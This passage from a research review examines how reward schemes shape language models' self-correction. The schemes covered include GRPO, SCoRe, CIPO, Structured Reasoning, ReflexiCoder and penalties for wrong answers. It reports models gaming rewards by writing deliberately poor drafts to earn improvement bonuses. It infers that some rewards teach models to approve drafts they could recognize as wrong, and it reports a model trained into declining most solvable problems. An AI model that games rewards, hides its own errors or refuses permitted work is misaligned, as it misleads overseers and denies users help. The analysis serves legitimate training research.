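The first stage of fine-tuning used 160,000 charts with their correct code and no revisions, good or bad. Afterwards, the model repeated itself four times out of five. A model can evidently lose the habit of revising just because its training contains no revisions.

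Imitating successful corrections does not always lead to copying. The second stage trained the model on 7,000 of them and nearly eliminated repeats. These corrections came from a much larger model, and the researchers kept only those that raised the score by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both choices probably helped, since every example contained a visible change. The model was attempting revisions again, but they still made the charts slightly worse on average.

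The researchers then compared several forms of reinforcement learning, using a simpler reward than in the final model:

| Reinforcement learning scheme | Repeated | Improved | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs trained, reward for the final score | 46.9% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Same, plus a bonus for any improvement | 0.3% | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Same, plus the bonus and half of the first score | 55.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
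| Several revisions of one shared draft | 16.8% | 14.4% | 8.4% |
| Shared draft first, then both programs, final score only | 21.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% |

The second row is not a success, because the model had learned to write such poor first programs (only 64.5% ran) that almost any second program was an improvement. This scheme gives one reward for both programs, so the first program is also rewarded when the second improves on it. SCoRe keeps the two rewards separate. Including half of the first program's score in the reward stopped the model from writing such poor first programs, but it went back to copying the first program.

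Tang, Zhang and colleagues say the model copies because it is weak at revising. Once a program runs, submitting a different one earns less reward on average than repeating it, so reinforcement learning favours repeating it. Gemini 1.5 Flash started with the same imbalance.

The way GRPO forms its groups probably also discourages revision. Suppose one member of a two-member group writes a draft that scores 0.9 and copies it, while the other writes a draft that scores 0.6 and improves it to 0.7. The copy gets an advantage of +1 and the successful correction gets −1, so training treats the correction as a negative example. If both members instead start from the same 0.6 draft, an improved version gets +1 and a copy gets −1. The shared-draft scheme groups responses this way, and it cut repeats from 46.9% to 16.8%.

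The benefit is easily lost. When the researchers started with shared drafts and then trained both programs with the bonus and half of the first score, the model repeated itself 81.1% of the time.

### Does the model have to be able to revise first?

In these experiments, reinforcement learning tended to strengthen what the model could already do. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Korean, where models are weaker at correcting errors. Given a problem and the beginning of a student's wrong solution, Llama 3.1-8B reached the right answer 68% of the time in English and 35% in Korean.

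The researchers trained three models with GRPO, giving +2 for a right final answer and −2 for a wrong one. They then gave each model 100 problems from each of two datasets, along with wrong solutions, and counted how often it found and corrected the mistake. They repeated the experiment with models they had first fine-tuned slightly on worked corrections that move from English into Korean. This fine-tuning changed only about 100 neurons that matter for handling Korean text.

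| Model | Grade-school problems: GRPO only | Same, fine-tuned first | Competition problems: GRPO only | Same, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

The models corrected much more when they were prepared before GRPO, and very little with GRPO alone. This is indirect evidence about failed revisions, because the negative reward applied to wrong final answers and not to revisions that scored below a draft. The study also compares two starting points for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that GRPO made any model revise less than it did before.

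A low rate of self-correction is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a model ignores mistakes or that it solves the problem from scratch. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low rate on grade-school problems to its ability to solve most of them directly, without visibly correcting anything.

### SCoRe on newer models

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, retrained SCoRe on two open models in November 2026. They kept the two stages, the correction prompt, and the bonus of 10, but trained for only 250 steps on Qwen3-8B and 100 on Gemma-2 9B, compared with 3,000 in the original mathematics experiment. They also used a harder test, in which the model had to write an argument against its own answer, judge that argument, and then answer again, rather than just being asked to check its answer. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

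| Model and training | First answer | Answer after the challenge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 53.3% | 50.0% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, first answers only | 54.1% | 50.1% | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | −2.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, none | 27.0% | 19.9% | −7.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, first answers only | 37.0% | 23.1% | −13.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 32.9% | 31.5% | −1.4 |

SCoRe reduced the loss on both models but did not turn it into a gain. These figures don't contradict the original result, because the argument pushes the model away from its answer and the training was much shorter.

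The trained models still changed their answers when challenged. In a separate test, Abbasloo and Cheng confronted each model's answers to 327 questions with arguments from 17 challengers, most of them other models. When Qwen3-8B was right and the challenger was wrong, it ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time before training and 49.1% after SCoRe. When the challenger was right, it ended with the right answer 84.1% of the time before training and 86.1% after. Training made the model neither less willing to change its answer nor better at changing it only when the challenger was right.

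The cases where both answers were wrong are the closest to correcting a mistake without help, because the model had to find a third answer. Qwen3-8B managed this 3.5% of the time before SCoRe and 3.2% after. For Gemma-2 9B, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.1%, but its first answers had improved, so the remaining cases were probably harder.

*ScRPO* (2025) also avoids rewarding the model for copying its drafts. In one training stage, the model corrects only answers it previously got wrong, so a copy is never right. The reward rose steadily for two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, peaking at 0.319 for the larger one, which has 7 billion parameters. However, a model trained this way gets no practice at leaving right drafts unchanged.

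Models may also need less protection from collapse than they did in 2024. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that just prompting current models to correct themselves raised accuracy, averaged across models, on every benchmark. The models still changed some right answers to wrong ones, at most 2.1% on SAT problems but up to 13.25% on two much harder benchmarks. If revising already scores better than copying the first answer when training begins, the reward that led Gemini 1.5 Flash to copy could favour revision from the first step.

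## Do penalties for bad revisions produce useful caution?

When revising usually makes answers worse, rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to copy its drafts. An explicit penalty for bad revisions might strengthen that habit, or it might teach the model to recognize which drafts to change and which to leave alone. The result depends largely on how much the reward scheme penalizes damaging a correct draft, revising without effect, and not revising at all.

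Two methods from 2026 penalize revisions very differently. Correction-oriented policy optimization (CIPO), from Ren and colleagues, adds a penalty only for revisions that do damage. The method in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) subtracts reward for every revision, even a successful one. The table gives the total reward for each outcome, excluding points for correct formatting.

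| Draft and what follows | Final answer only | CIPO | Structured Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, revised, still wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Wrong, revised, then right | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Right, left alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, revised, still right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right, revised, then wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Neither CIPO nor SCoRe's bonus penalizes a failed attempt to repair a wrong draft more than copying it. *ManimCode* (2026), which trains a model to write programs for educational animations, likewise gives −1 to a revision that breaks a working program, but 0 to both a failed repair of a broken program and a near-duplicate of the draft. Of these schemes, only Structured Reasoning can penalize a model for trying to fix a wrong draft.

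### A penalty for damage alone

CIPO adds practice in revising to ordinary GRPO training. At each step, it takes some of the model's recent answers, both right and wrong, and puts each one in a new prompt as a candidate solution of unknown correctness. The model then writes eight revisions of each. The method prefers problems that the model solves in three to six of eight attempts, and a controller keeps the share of right drafts between 20% and 80%. The reward for a revision is

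$$r_2 - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[r_1 = 1 \text{ and } r_2 = 0],$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right draft or revision and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is 1.

Ren and colleagues tested correction on two benchmarks. They used Qwen3-4B for CriticBench, which covers several kinds of reasoning, and Seed-Coder-8B for DebugBench, a set of programs with bugs to fix.

| Test of correction | Before training | GRPO | CIPO |
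|---|---|---|---|
| CriticBench, mathematics | 67.6% | 70.7% | 75.4% |
| CriticBench, symbolic reasoning | 86.7% | 89.8% | 92.7% |
| CriticBench, algorithmic reasoning | 71.6% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| CriticBench, common sense | 49.1% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| DebugBench | 60.8% | 62.5% | 65.0% |

The DebugBench gains are evidence that the model didn't learn to leave all drafts alone, because every program in that benchmark has a bug and leaving them unchanged would have lowered its score. But the benchmark has no working programs, so it can't show whether the model leaves those alone. The gains may also come partly from better problem solving, because CIPO's training prompt only asks the model to refer to the candidate solution and provide its own, which it can do by starting from scratch.

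The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the damage penalty lowered accuracy the most, from an average of 64.38% to 57.41% on six mathematics benchmarks, below the 59.83% that GRPO reached without any practice in revising. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 44.9% to 34.2%. These scores are for answering problems directly, with no draft in the prompt. The penalty therefore improved accuracy, but Ren and colleagues did not report attempt, repair or damage rates for either version, so the ablation does not show whether it made the model more careful when revising.

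According to the published formulas, the penalty should not change how strongly training discourages a damaging revision. CIPO compares the eight revisions of a draft only with one another, and the penalty applies only when the draft is right. Suppose six revisions of a right draft stay right and two become wrong. Without the penalty, the rewards are 1 and 0, which give advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. With the penalty, the rewards are 1 and −1. This doubles the gap between right and wrong revisions, but it also doubles the standard deviation that the gap is divided by, so the advantages stay the same.

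The penalty does affect the controller, which adds correct drafts when revisions of them earn less than 0.80 on average. The penalty lowers the damage rate that triggers this from 20% to 10%. For example, if the model damages 12% of the correct drafts, the average is 0.88 without the penalty and 0.76 with it, so the controller adds more only when the penalty is used.

If this inference is right, the penalty works mainly by giving the model more practice with right drafts. The right-to-right examples that Kumar and colleagues added to STaR had a similar purpose and reduced damage without a penalty. A fixed, equal mix of right and wrong drafts scored 60.19%, below the full method, so the mix seems to matter. It is less clear why a shortage of right drafts would lower accuracy on first attempts by seven points.

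### A cost for every revision

Han and colleagues designed their penalties after a pilot study of four open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models attempted the MATH500 problems, and GPT-4.1 traced how each model's answer changed as it reasoned. More than 90% of revisions kept a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong.

That figure probably overstates how often a serious attempt at correction achieves nothing. GPT-4.1 was prompted to record each restatement of the same answer separately, so merely confirming an answer seems to have counted as revising it. These revisions also happened within a single response, whereas models in most of the studies discussed so far were asked for a separate second answer.

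In Structured Reasoning, the model writes an answer and then a critique that ends in a verdict of right or wrong. If the verdict is "wrong", a revision follows. After some fine-tuning on examples in this format, the first stage of reinforcement learning rewards right answers and accurate verdicts. The second stage rewards a right final answer with 1 point and applies these penalties:

- 0.1 for a successful repair
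- 0.3 for a failed repair
- 0.5 for revising a right draft, whether or not the revision damages it

The paper's stated principle is that damage should carry a larger penalty than a needless revision, but its appendix lists the same penalty for both. Damage still lowers the total score more, because it also loses the point for a correct final answer.

These values imply a minimum chance of success. If the model knows that its draft is wrong and can repair it with probability $p$, revising earns on average

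$$0.9p - 0.3(1-p) = 1.2p - 0.3.$$

Leaving the draft alone earns 0, so revising is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 25%. If only the final answer were rewarded, any chance of success would justify an attempt.

Usually the model is not sure. Let $q$ be the probability that the draft is wrong and $k$ the probability that a right draft survives revision. A right draft earns 1 if left alone and $k - 0.5$ on average if revised, so revising is worthwhile only if

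$$q\,(1.2p - 0.3) > (1-q)(1.5 - k).$$

| Chance that the draft is wrong | Success rate needed if revision never damages a right draft | Success rate needed if revision damages one right draft in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 31% |
| 70% | 43% | 46% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 40% | 88% | 100% |

If the chance that the draft is wrong is below 36%, no success rate is high enough to justify revising. If only the final answer were rewarded, a model in the right-hand column with a 50% chance of a wrong draft would need a success rate of just 10%.

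Figures from the first training stage show roughly where a real model falls in this table. On MATH500, the trained Qwen2.5-7B judged drafts correctly 87% of the time. The precision and recall that Han and colleagues report imply that about 70% of the drafts it called wrong really were wrong. With no other information about a draft, it would need a success rate of at least 43% to gain from revising.

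But the model can't call a draft wrong and stop there without losing its format reward, because the format rules require a revision after a verdict of "wrong". A model that recognizes a wrong draft but has only a 10% chance of repairing it would lose 0.18 points on average by revising. If it calls the draft right instead, it loses nothing and keeps the format reward.

The second stage no longer rewards accurate verdicts, and it trains the critique along with the rest of the response. Training may therefore teach the model to approve drafts that it could have recognized as wrong. This is an inference from the reward, since Han and colleagues report verdict accuracy only up to the end of the first stage, before this incentive appears. Keeping the first stage's reward of 1 point for an accurate verdict would remove the incentive, because admitting the error would then earn at least 0.7 points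 even if the repair always failed.

The researchers also varied the reward and penalty weights on Qwen2.5-3B. Doubling the weight of the revision penalties raises the break-even success rate for a draft known to be wrong from 25% to 43%, and doubling the reward for a right final answer lowers it to 14%. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks changed little, from 31.0% with the original weights to 29.9% with heavier penalties and 29.7% with the larger reward. The model may have revised about equally often in all three runs, or its revisions may have had little effect on accuracy. The study doesn't include revision rates, which could show which explanation is right.

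The full method averaged 48.0% over eight benchmarks on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 46.6% for GRPO and 43.9% after the first stage alone. The second stage also trains the first answers, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the penalties. On MATH500, the trained 3-billion-parameter model's responses were up to half as long as the comparison methods' responses. Han and colleagues attribute this to the model stopping once its draft is right, but a model that stopped too readily on wrong drafts would also write shorter responses.

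### A penalty for standing still

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, penalize a lack of progress as well as a decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to write a program, reflect on it and rewrite it, without running any tests in between. During training, each version earns a score equal to the share of tests it passes. If the draft scores $r_1$ and a single revision scores $r_2$, the published formula and settings reduce to

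$$R = 1.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_2 = 1] + 0.25\,m + (r_2 - r_1),$$

plus 1 point for correct formatting. The term $m$ is $\tanh((r_2 - r_1)/0.1)$ if the score changes, −1 if it stays the same below the maximum, and +0.05 if it stays at the maximum. The table applies this to programs with ten tests.

| Tests passed by the draft | Tests passed by the revision | $m$ | Reward without the format point |
|---|---|---|---|
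| 6 | 10 | +1.00 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 7 | +0.76 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 6 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 5 | −0.76 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 4 | −0.96 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 10 | +0.05 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 4 | −1.00 | −0.85 |
| 0 | 10 | +1.00 | 2.75 |

Copying the draft that passes six of the ten tests earns only slightly more than breaking one of those six. A rewrite that will pass either all ten tests or only four needs just a 7% chance of passing all ten to be a better choice than copying. A scheme can therefore penalize bad revisions and still encourage ambitious ones, provided that it also gives a low reward for copying a faulty draft.

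The formula also gives a higher reward to a program that fails every test and is then repaired (2.75) than to one that is right from the start (1.51). Jiang and colleagues write that responses whose first solution is already correct get the highest rewards, but under their published values they don't. In the chart experiments of Tang, Zhang and colleagues, a bonus for improvement trained the model to write poor drafts.

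At test time, the trained model reflected and rewrote its code exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench, a harder set of programming tasks. The prompt requires the model to label each reflection as finding a bug or suggesting only an optimization. After fixing a bug it must reflect again, and after an optimization it must stop. If the model followed these rules, it judged virtually every draft correct, yet only 36.8% of its final BigCodeBench programs were right.

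The reward may have encouraged this. The model earns 2.15 if it repairs the 6-test draft in one cycle and stops, but about 1.52 if it reports the bug, repairs the program and then reflects again as instructed. The difference arises mainly because the formula divides one of the bonuses for a correct program by the number of cycles. As with Structured Reasoning, a model could gain by not admitting an error. The model can follow the longer procedure, though. In a published example, it finds a comparison that should be strict, corrects it, and then optimizes the program in a second cycle.

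The scores suggest that revising helps a little:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, untrained | ReflexiCoder, single attempt | ReflexiCoder, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 70.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

On HumanEval, the last two columns differ by only two problems. This difference also doesn't measure the gain from draft to revision, because the single attempts came from a different prompt that didn't mention reflection. The model reasoned longer in those attempts, using about 2,700 tokens per HumanEval problem compared with 1,740 in the reflective mode. The paper doesn't give scores for the reflective drafts. They may have been as good as the single attempts, or they may have been worse, in which case revising helped more than the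 table suggests.

Removing $m$ from the reward lowered single-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 52.2% to 39.2%, but on BigCodeBench only from 35.0% to 34.7%. Since $m$ contains the reward for progress as well as both penalties, this ablation can't isolate the effect of the penalties. The penalties were also not enough for the smallest model Jiang and colleagues trained, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The part of its reward that depends on progress and a correct final program fell early in training and then stayed negative.

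### Less damage without a damage penalty

Tang, Zhang and colleagues measured damage in their chart experiments but did not penalize it separately. They trained their final model with shared drafts first, then rewarded only the final score. The table compares this model with the one they started from.

| Model | Repeated its program | Improved the chart | Made the chart worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 10.9% | 8.1% | 13.9% |
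| MM-ReCoder, fully trained | 2.2% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Damage fell by two-thirds while improvements held nearly steady, even though the trained model's better drafts left less to improve. The model also copied its drafts less often, so copying can't explain the drop in damage. These results are close to what we would expect from selective caution. However, most of the trained model's revisions changed the code without changing the score, so it seems to have learned to make harmless edits to good drafts instead of leaving them alone.

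The researchers also varied the weights on the first program's score and on the bonus for any improvement. For these tests, they used a simpler reward and trained both programs together throughout.

| Weight of the first score | Bonus for improvement | Repeated | Improved | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 77.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 45.9% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
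| 1 | 0.1 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The first two rows again show models that wrote poor drafts and then improved them. With the larger bonus, the second programs were worse as well, averaging 77.7 out of 100 compared with 83.2. In the last row, the model almost never repeated its program exactly, but its changes hardly ever affected the score. Anyone who counted only exact repeats would conclude that this model revised nearly everything.

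Tang, Zhang and colleagues examined 26 charts that the final model had made worse. In 8 cases it had misjudged what was wrong with its first chart. In 13 it had identified the problem correctly but written code that failed to fix it, and in 5 it had fixed the problem but broken something else. A penalty for making charts worse applies equally to all 26. If the model responds by revising less, it also makes fewer attempts in which its diagnosis is right and only the code is poor.

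### Telling selective caution from blanket caution

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) defines the harm rate as the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate as the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right. When a model's drafts are mostly right, a small harm rate can cancel out a much larger recovery rate. Suppose that 90% of the drafts are right. A harm rate of 2% lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, and a recovery rate of 18% raises it by 1.8 points. If a penalty halved both rates or stopped the model from revising, second-attempt accuracy would still be 90%.

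A model can make fewer changes and still be more accurate. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) studies models that fill in tokens in a flexible order and can later change them. One version had extra training to keep tokens that were already correct. It made 1.27 changes per response and answered 44.1% of the problems correctly, while a separately trained version without it made 2.31 changes and answered 7.5% correctly. In other comparisons in the paper, allowing revisions still raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points, so the remaining changes were useful. However, these are changes to individual tokens within one answer, and the extra training rewarded keeping good tokens instead of penalizing bad changes.

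Among the trained correctors, SCoRe on mathematics and MM-ReCoder come closest to selective caution, but neither result shows that a penalty was responsible. CIPO's DebugBench score is evidence against blanket caution, but it doesn't show what the model does with correct drafts.

The results for Structured Reasoning would fit blanket caution equally well. A model that recognizes its errors should give shorter and more accurate responses, but so should one that writes better drafts and approves nearly all of them. ReflexiCoder's single cycle could mean that most of its changes are cosmetic, but not that it stopped attempting them, because it always revises.

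To find out whether a penalty produces useful caution, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it, give both versions the same right and wrong drafts, and record the attempt rate for each kind of draft, along with the harm and recovery rates. They should also test each version on its own drafts, because a penalty can change the quality of the drafts as well as the revisions. For methods that require a verdict first, they could measure verdict accuracy after the penalty stage to see whether the model recognizes errors better or only reports them less often.

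## Are hard corrections discouraged more than easy ones?

Preference pairs don't record the size of a gain or loss, so training on them discourages ambitious fixes, which often fail but can bring large gains when they work.

Suppose a model can do one of two things with a faulty draft. An ambitious fix gains 5 points one time in five and otherwise loses 1. A small edit gains 0.1 points seven times in ten and otherwise loses 0.1. The mean gains are

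$$0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1 = +0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 0.1 = +0.04.$$

The ambitious fix is, on average, five times as good as the small edit. But if the pipeline compares each result with a copy of the draft, it labels the ambitious fix as rejected in four pairs out of five and the small edit as chosen in seven out of ten. Sibling pairs that compare an ambitious fix with a small edit have the same bias, because the small edit wins four times out of five.

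### Restoring the size of the gain

One possible remedy is to add a margin $m$ to the DPO loss, so that the model has to favour the chosen response more strongly when the score gap is large:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l - m)$$

The table compares this with two alternatives, using the same calculation as for one-way pairs earlier. The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell in advance which attempts will work. Each figure is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of making that change rather than keeping the draft, when $\beta$ is 0.5.

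| Training signal | Ambitious fix | Small edit |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.06 | 5.4 |
| DPO with the score gap as the margin | 0.015 | 5.9 |
| DPO with each pair weighted by its score gap | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Squared loss with the score gap as the target | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The margin makes the bias worse because there is a limit to how hard one pair can push the model. At the optimum without margins, each successful ambitious fix already pushes at 80% of that limit and each failure at 20%. A margin can therefore increase the push from a success by at most a quarter, but can multiply the push from a failure by up to five.

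Weighting the pairs makes the ambitious fix more attractive than keeping the draft, but still less attractive than the small edit. The result depends on the ratio of total gains to total losses, which is 1.25 for the ambitious fix and 2.33 for the small edit. Only the squared loss ranks the two by their mean gain.

In reinforcement learning, a reward equal to the change in score favours the ambitious fix on average, unless the algorithm rescales the reward. GRPO rescales it by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one revision in a group of eight changes the draft and the other seven copy it, the standard deviation is proportional to the size of the change in score. The changed version then gets an advantage of +2.65 for any gain and −2.65 for any loss, so GRPO discards the size of the gain, just as a preference pair does. The ambitious fix averages −1.59 and the small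 edit +1.06. Without the division, the averages are +0.175 and +0.035.

Cho and colleagues avoid this problem because their reward measures the share of tests passed and their algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DR-GRPO, a variant of GRPO, also omits the division. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that DR-GRPO averaged 58.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for GRPO. But we can't learn much about ambitious fixes from this comparison, because the rewards were all-or-nothing and DR-GRPO also changes how the loss treats long answers.

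Even without rescaling, the benefit of an ambitious fix is hard to detect. Its outcomes have a standard deviation of 2.4, twelve times the mean gain, so it takes about 144 attempts for the standard error to shrink to the size of the mean, compared with about five for the small edit. If a batch contains eight ambitious attempts, there is a 17% chance that all of them fail, and after a few such batches the model could attempt the fix too rarely for training to recover it.

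### Repairs that first make things worse

Some repairs have to lower the score before they raise it. Suppose a program that passes 6 of 10 tests needs a new data structure. The first revision introduces it but breaks the functions written for the old one, so only 3 tests pass. The second revision updates those functions, and all 10 pass. A pipeline that compares each version with the previous one would reject the first revision, even though the second depends on it.

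In reinforcement learning, each step's reward depends on how credit is shared. If each revision is rewarded only for its own change in score, the preparatory step gets −0.3 and the final one gets +0.7. If both are rewarded for the total change, each gets +0.4, the same as a direct repair.

The formula of Cho and colleagues credits the whole sequence but gives later changes more weight. They trained with two attempts. For three, the formula becomes

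$$R = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.5\,(r_2 - r_1) + (r_3 - r_2).$$

| Tests passed by the three versions | Reward |
|---|---|
| 6, 10, 10 | 0.35 |
| 6, 6, 10 | 0.55 |
| 6, 3, 10 | 0.70 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 0.15 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 0.00 |

With three attempts, this reward could even encourage needless damage, because the detour through 3 tests earns twice as much as an immediate repair. With only two attempts, training would end at the preparatory step, which earns 0, while copying the draft earns 0.3.

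Lee and colleagues' method, DASH, assigns credit within a single response. It splits the model's reasoning wherever the model commits to an answer, then rewards stretches that end in a right answer and penalizes stretches that end in a wrong one. Suppose a model commits to a wrong answer, tries a new approach that produces another wrong answer, and then uses the contradiction between the two answers to find the right one. GRPO would normally reward the whole response, but DASH's published formula penalizes the stretch containing the new approach.

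Adding DASH to DR-GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%. The model's responses contained 13% more phrases pointing out a contradiction, but 41% fewer announcing a change of approach, which is about the most ambitious correction a model can make partway through a solution. Phrases announcing a change of approach were more than four times as common in wrong responses as in right ones, so many of the changes the model stopped making were probably unproductive. But on AIME 2025, where DR-GRPO scored lowest, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The contest has few problems, so the drop is only weak evidence that the model gave up useful changes of approach.

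### Good fixes that the scorer rejects

A scorer can also mark a good fix as bad, which is called a false negative. Ambitious fixes are probably more prone to this, because tests often depend on details such as function names or the order of results, and a rewrite is more likely than a small edit to change them.

Even the same error rate hurts the ambitious fix more. If the scorer records a share $\alpha$ of the successes as failures, the mean gains become

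$$1.2\,(1-\alpha) - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.14\,(1-\alpha) - 0.1.$$

An error rate of 10% removes 60% of the ambitious fix's apparent gain and 35% of the small edit's. The ambitious fix stops looking worthwhile at an error rate of 17%, and the small edit at 29%.

One experiment found only small effects from false negatives. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO while deliberately reversing some of the scorer's verdicts. The table gives averages over six benchmarks and three training runs.

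| Errors added to the scorer | Accuracy | At least one of 32 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 70.1% |
| 5% of right answers marked wrong | 48.2% | 69.8% |
| 10% of right answers marked wrong | 47.8% | 69.3% |
| 5% of wrong answers marked right | 47.6% | 68.9% |
| 10% of wrong answers marked right | 46.8% | 67.7% |

Accuracy varied by about half a point between runs, so the drop with 5% false negatives could be due to chance. False positives did more harm, perhaps because hard problems produce many more wrong answers than right ones. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, a false-positive rate of 5% means that nearly a third of the answers marked correct are wrong.

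This experiment concerned first attempts and spread the errors evenly over them. Fu and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover errors that depend on the response itself, such as when a scorer often rejects unusual rewrites. If 8% of successful repairs are ambitious, a scorer could wrongly reject half of those and only 1% of the others, and its overall false-negative rate would still be about 5%. The ambitious fix stops looking worthwhile when the scorer rejects 17% of its successes, which is far less than half.

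### What researchers have measured directly

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of training on failed revisions on hard repairs, in coding agents or elsewhere. Such an experiment would have to measure how often a model attempts hard and easy repairs, or how large its edits are in each case, before and after that training. Kumar et al. and Cho et al. measured the size of edits but did not break it down by difficulty.

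A related experiment varied the size of the correction. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on problems the models had failed in all 16 attempts. A larger model with access to the reference answer made the smallest edit that corrected a failed attempt. The edited version was the chosen response, and the failed attempt was the rejected one. The prompt contained only the problem, so these were problem-only pairs.

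Deshmukh and colleagues found that larger corrections made the models worse at other problems. Retention, or accuracy on held-out problems from the same benchmark, was 0.916 with minimal edits but 0.744 with reference solutions unrelated to the model's own attempt. Their theoretical analysis gives an upper bound on how far training moves the model. This bound is proportional to $mH$, where $m$ is the size of the edit and $H$ is the maximum length of the answer, so it grows linearly with length when only a few tokens are edited and with the square of the length when the whole answer is rewritten.

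Learning a large correction therefore has a downside even when the correction is right, which gives developers a reason to train mostly on small ones. But the study doesn't show whether the models attempted fewer large corrections afterwards.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Question answering provides better evidence about attempts, because the model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if only right answers earn points, guessing is always at least as good as declining. They propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains from answering if

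$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is true when $p$ is above $t$. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 points sets it at 90%. The same penalty therefore discourages answers to hard questions first.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with GRPO in *TruthRL*. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including declining. Another received the same rewards, except that declining earned 0. Both trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and then answered questions from four datasets with retrieved documents in the prompt.

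| Dataset | Attempted, declining earns −1 | Right | Attempted, declining earns 0 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 99.8% | 60.3% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| NaturalQuestions | 100.0% | 59.5% | 78.6% | 53.7% |
| HotpotQA | 99.9% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| MuSiQue | 99.8% | 26.1% | 30.9% | 15.0% |

The second model attempted far fewer questions than the first on MuSiQue, where answers require several steps of reasoning. It gave 43% fewer right answers there, compared with 6% to 17% fewer on the other datasets. So attempts fell most on hard questions, although MuSiQue also differs from the training data in other ways.

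The caution was fairly selective, though. Judging by the differences between the two models, only about 16% of the missing attempts on MuSiQue would have been right, and 32% on HotpotQA. Both are well below the 50% threshold the reward implies.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining on CRAG:

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Attempted | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
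| 0 | 50% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 50.5% |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for declining to answer reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

A model can learn to decline most problems even when its training includes no penalty. The R-Tuning method trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. When Wei and colleagues tested an R-Tuning model on grade-school mathematics, it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, although the model had solved 83.0% before this training. The model trained with a reward of 0 for declining declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

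Released models also differ widely in how often they attempt an answer. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions on SimpleQA, a factual test, and got 22% of all the questions right. The older o4-mini answered 99% and got 24% right. These models differ in many other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of penalties.

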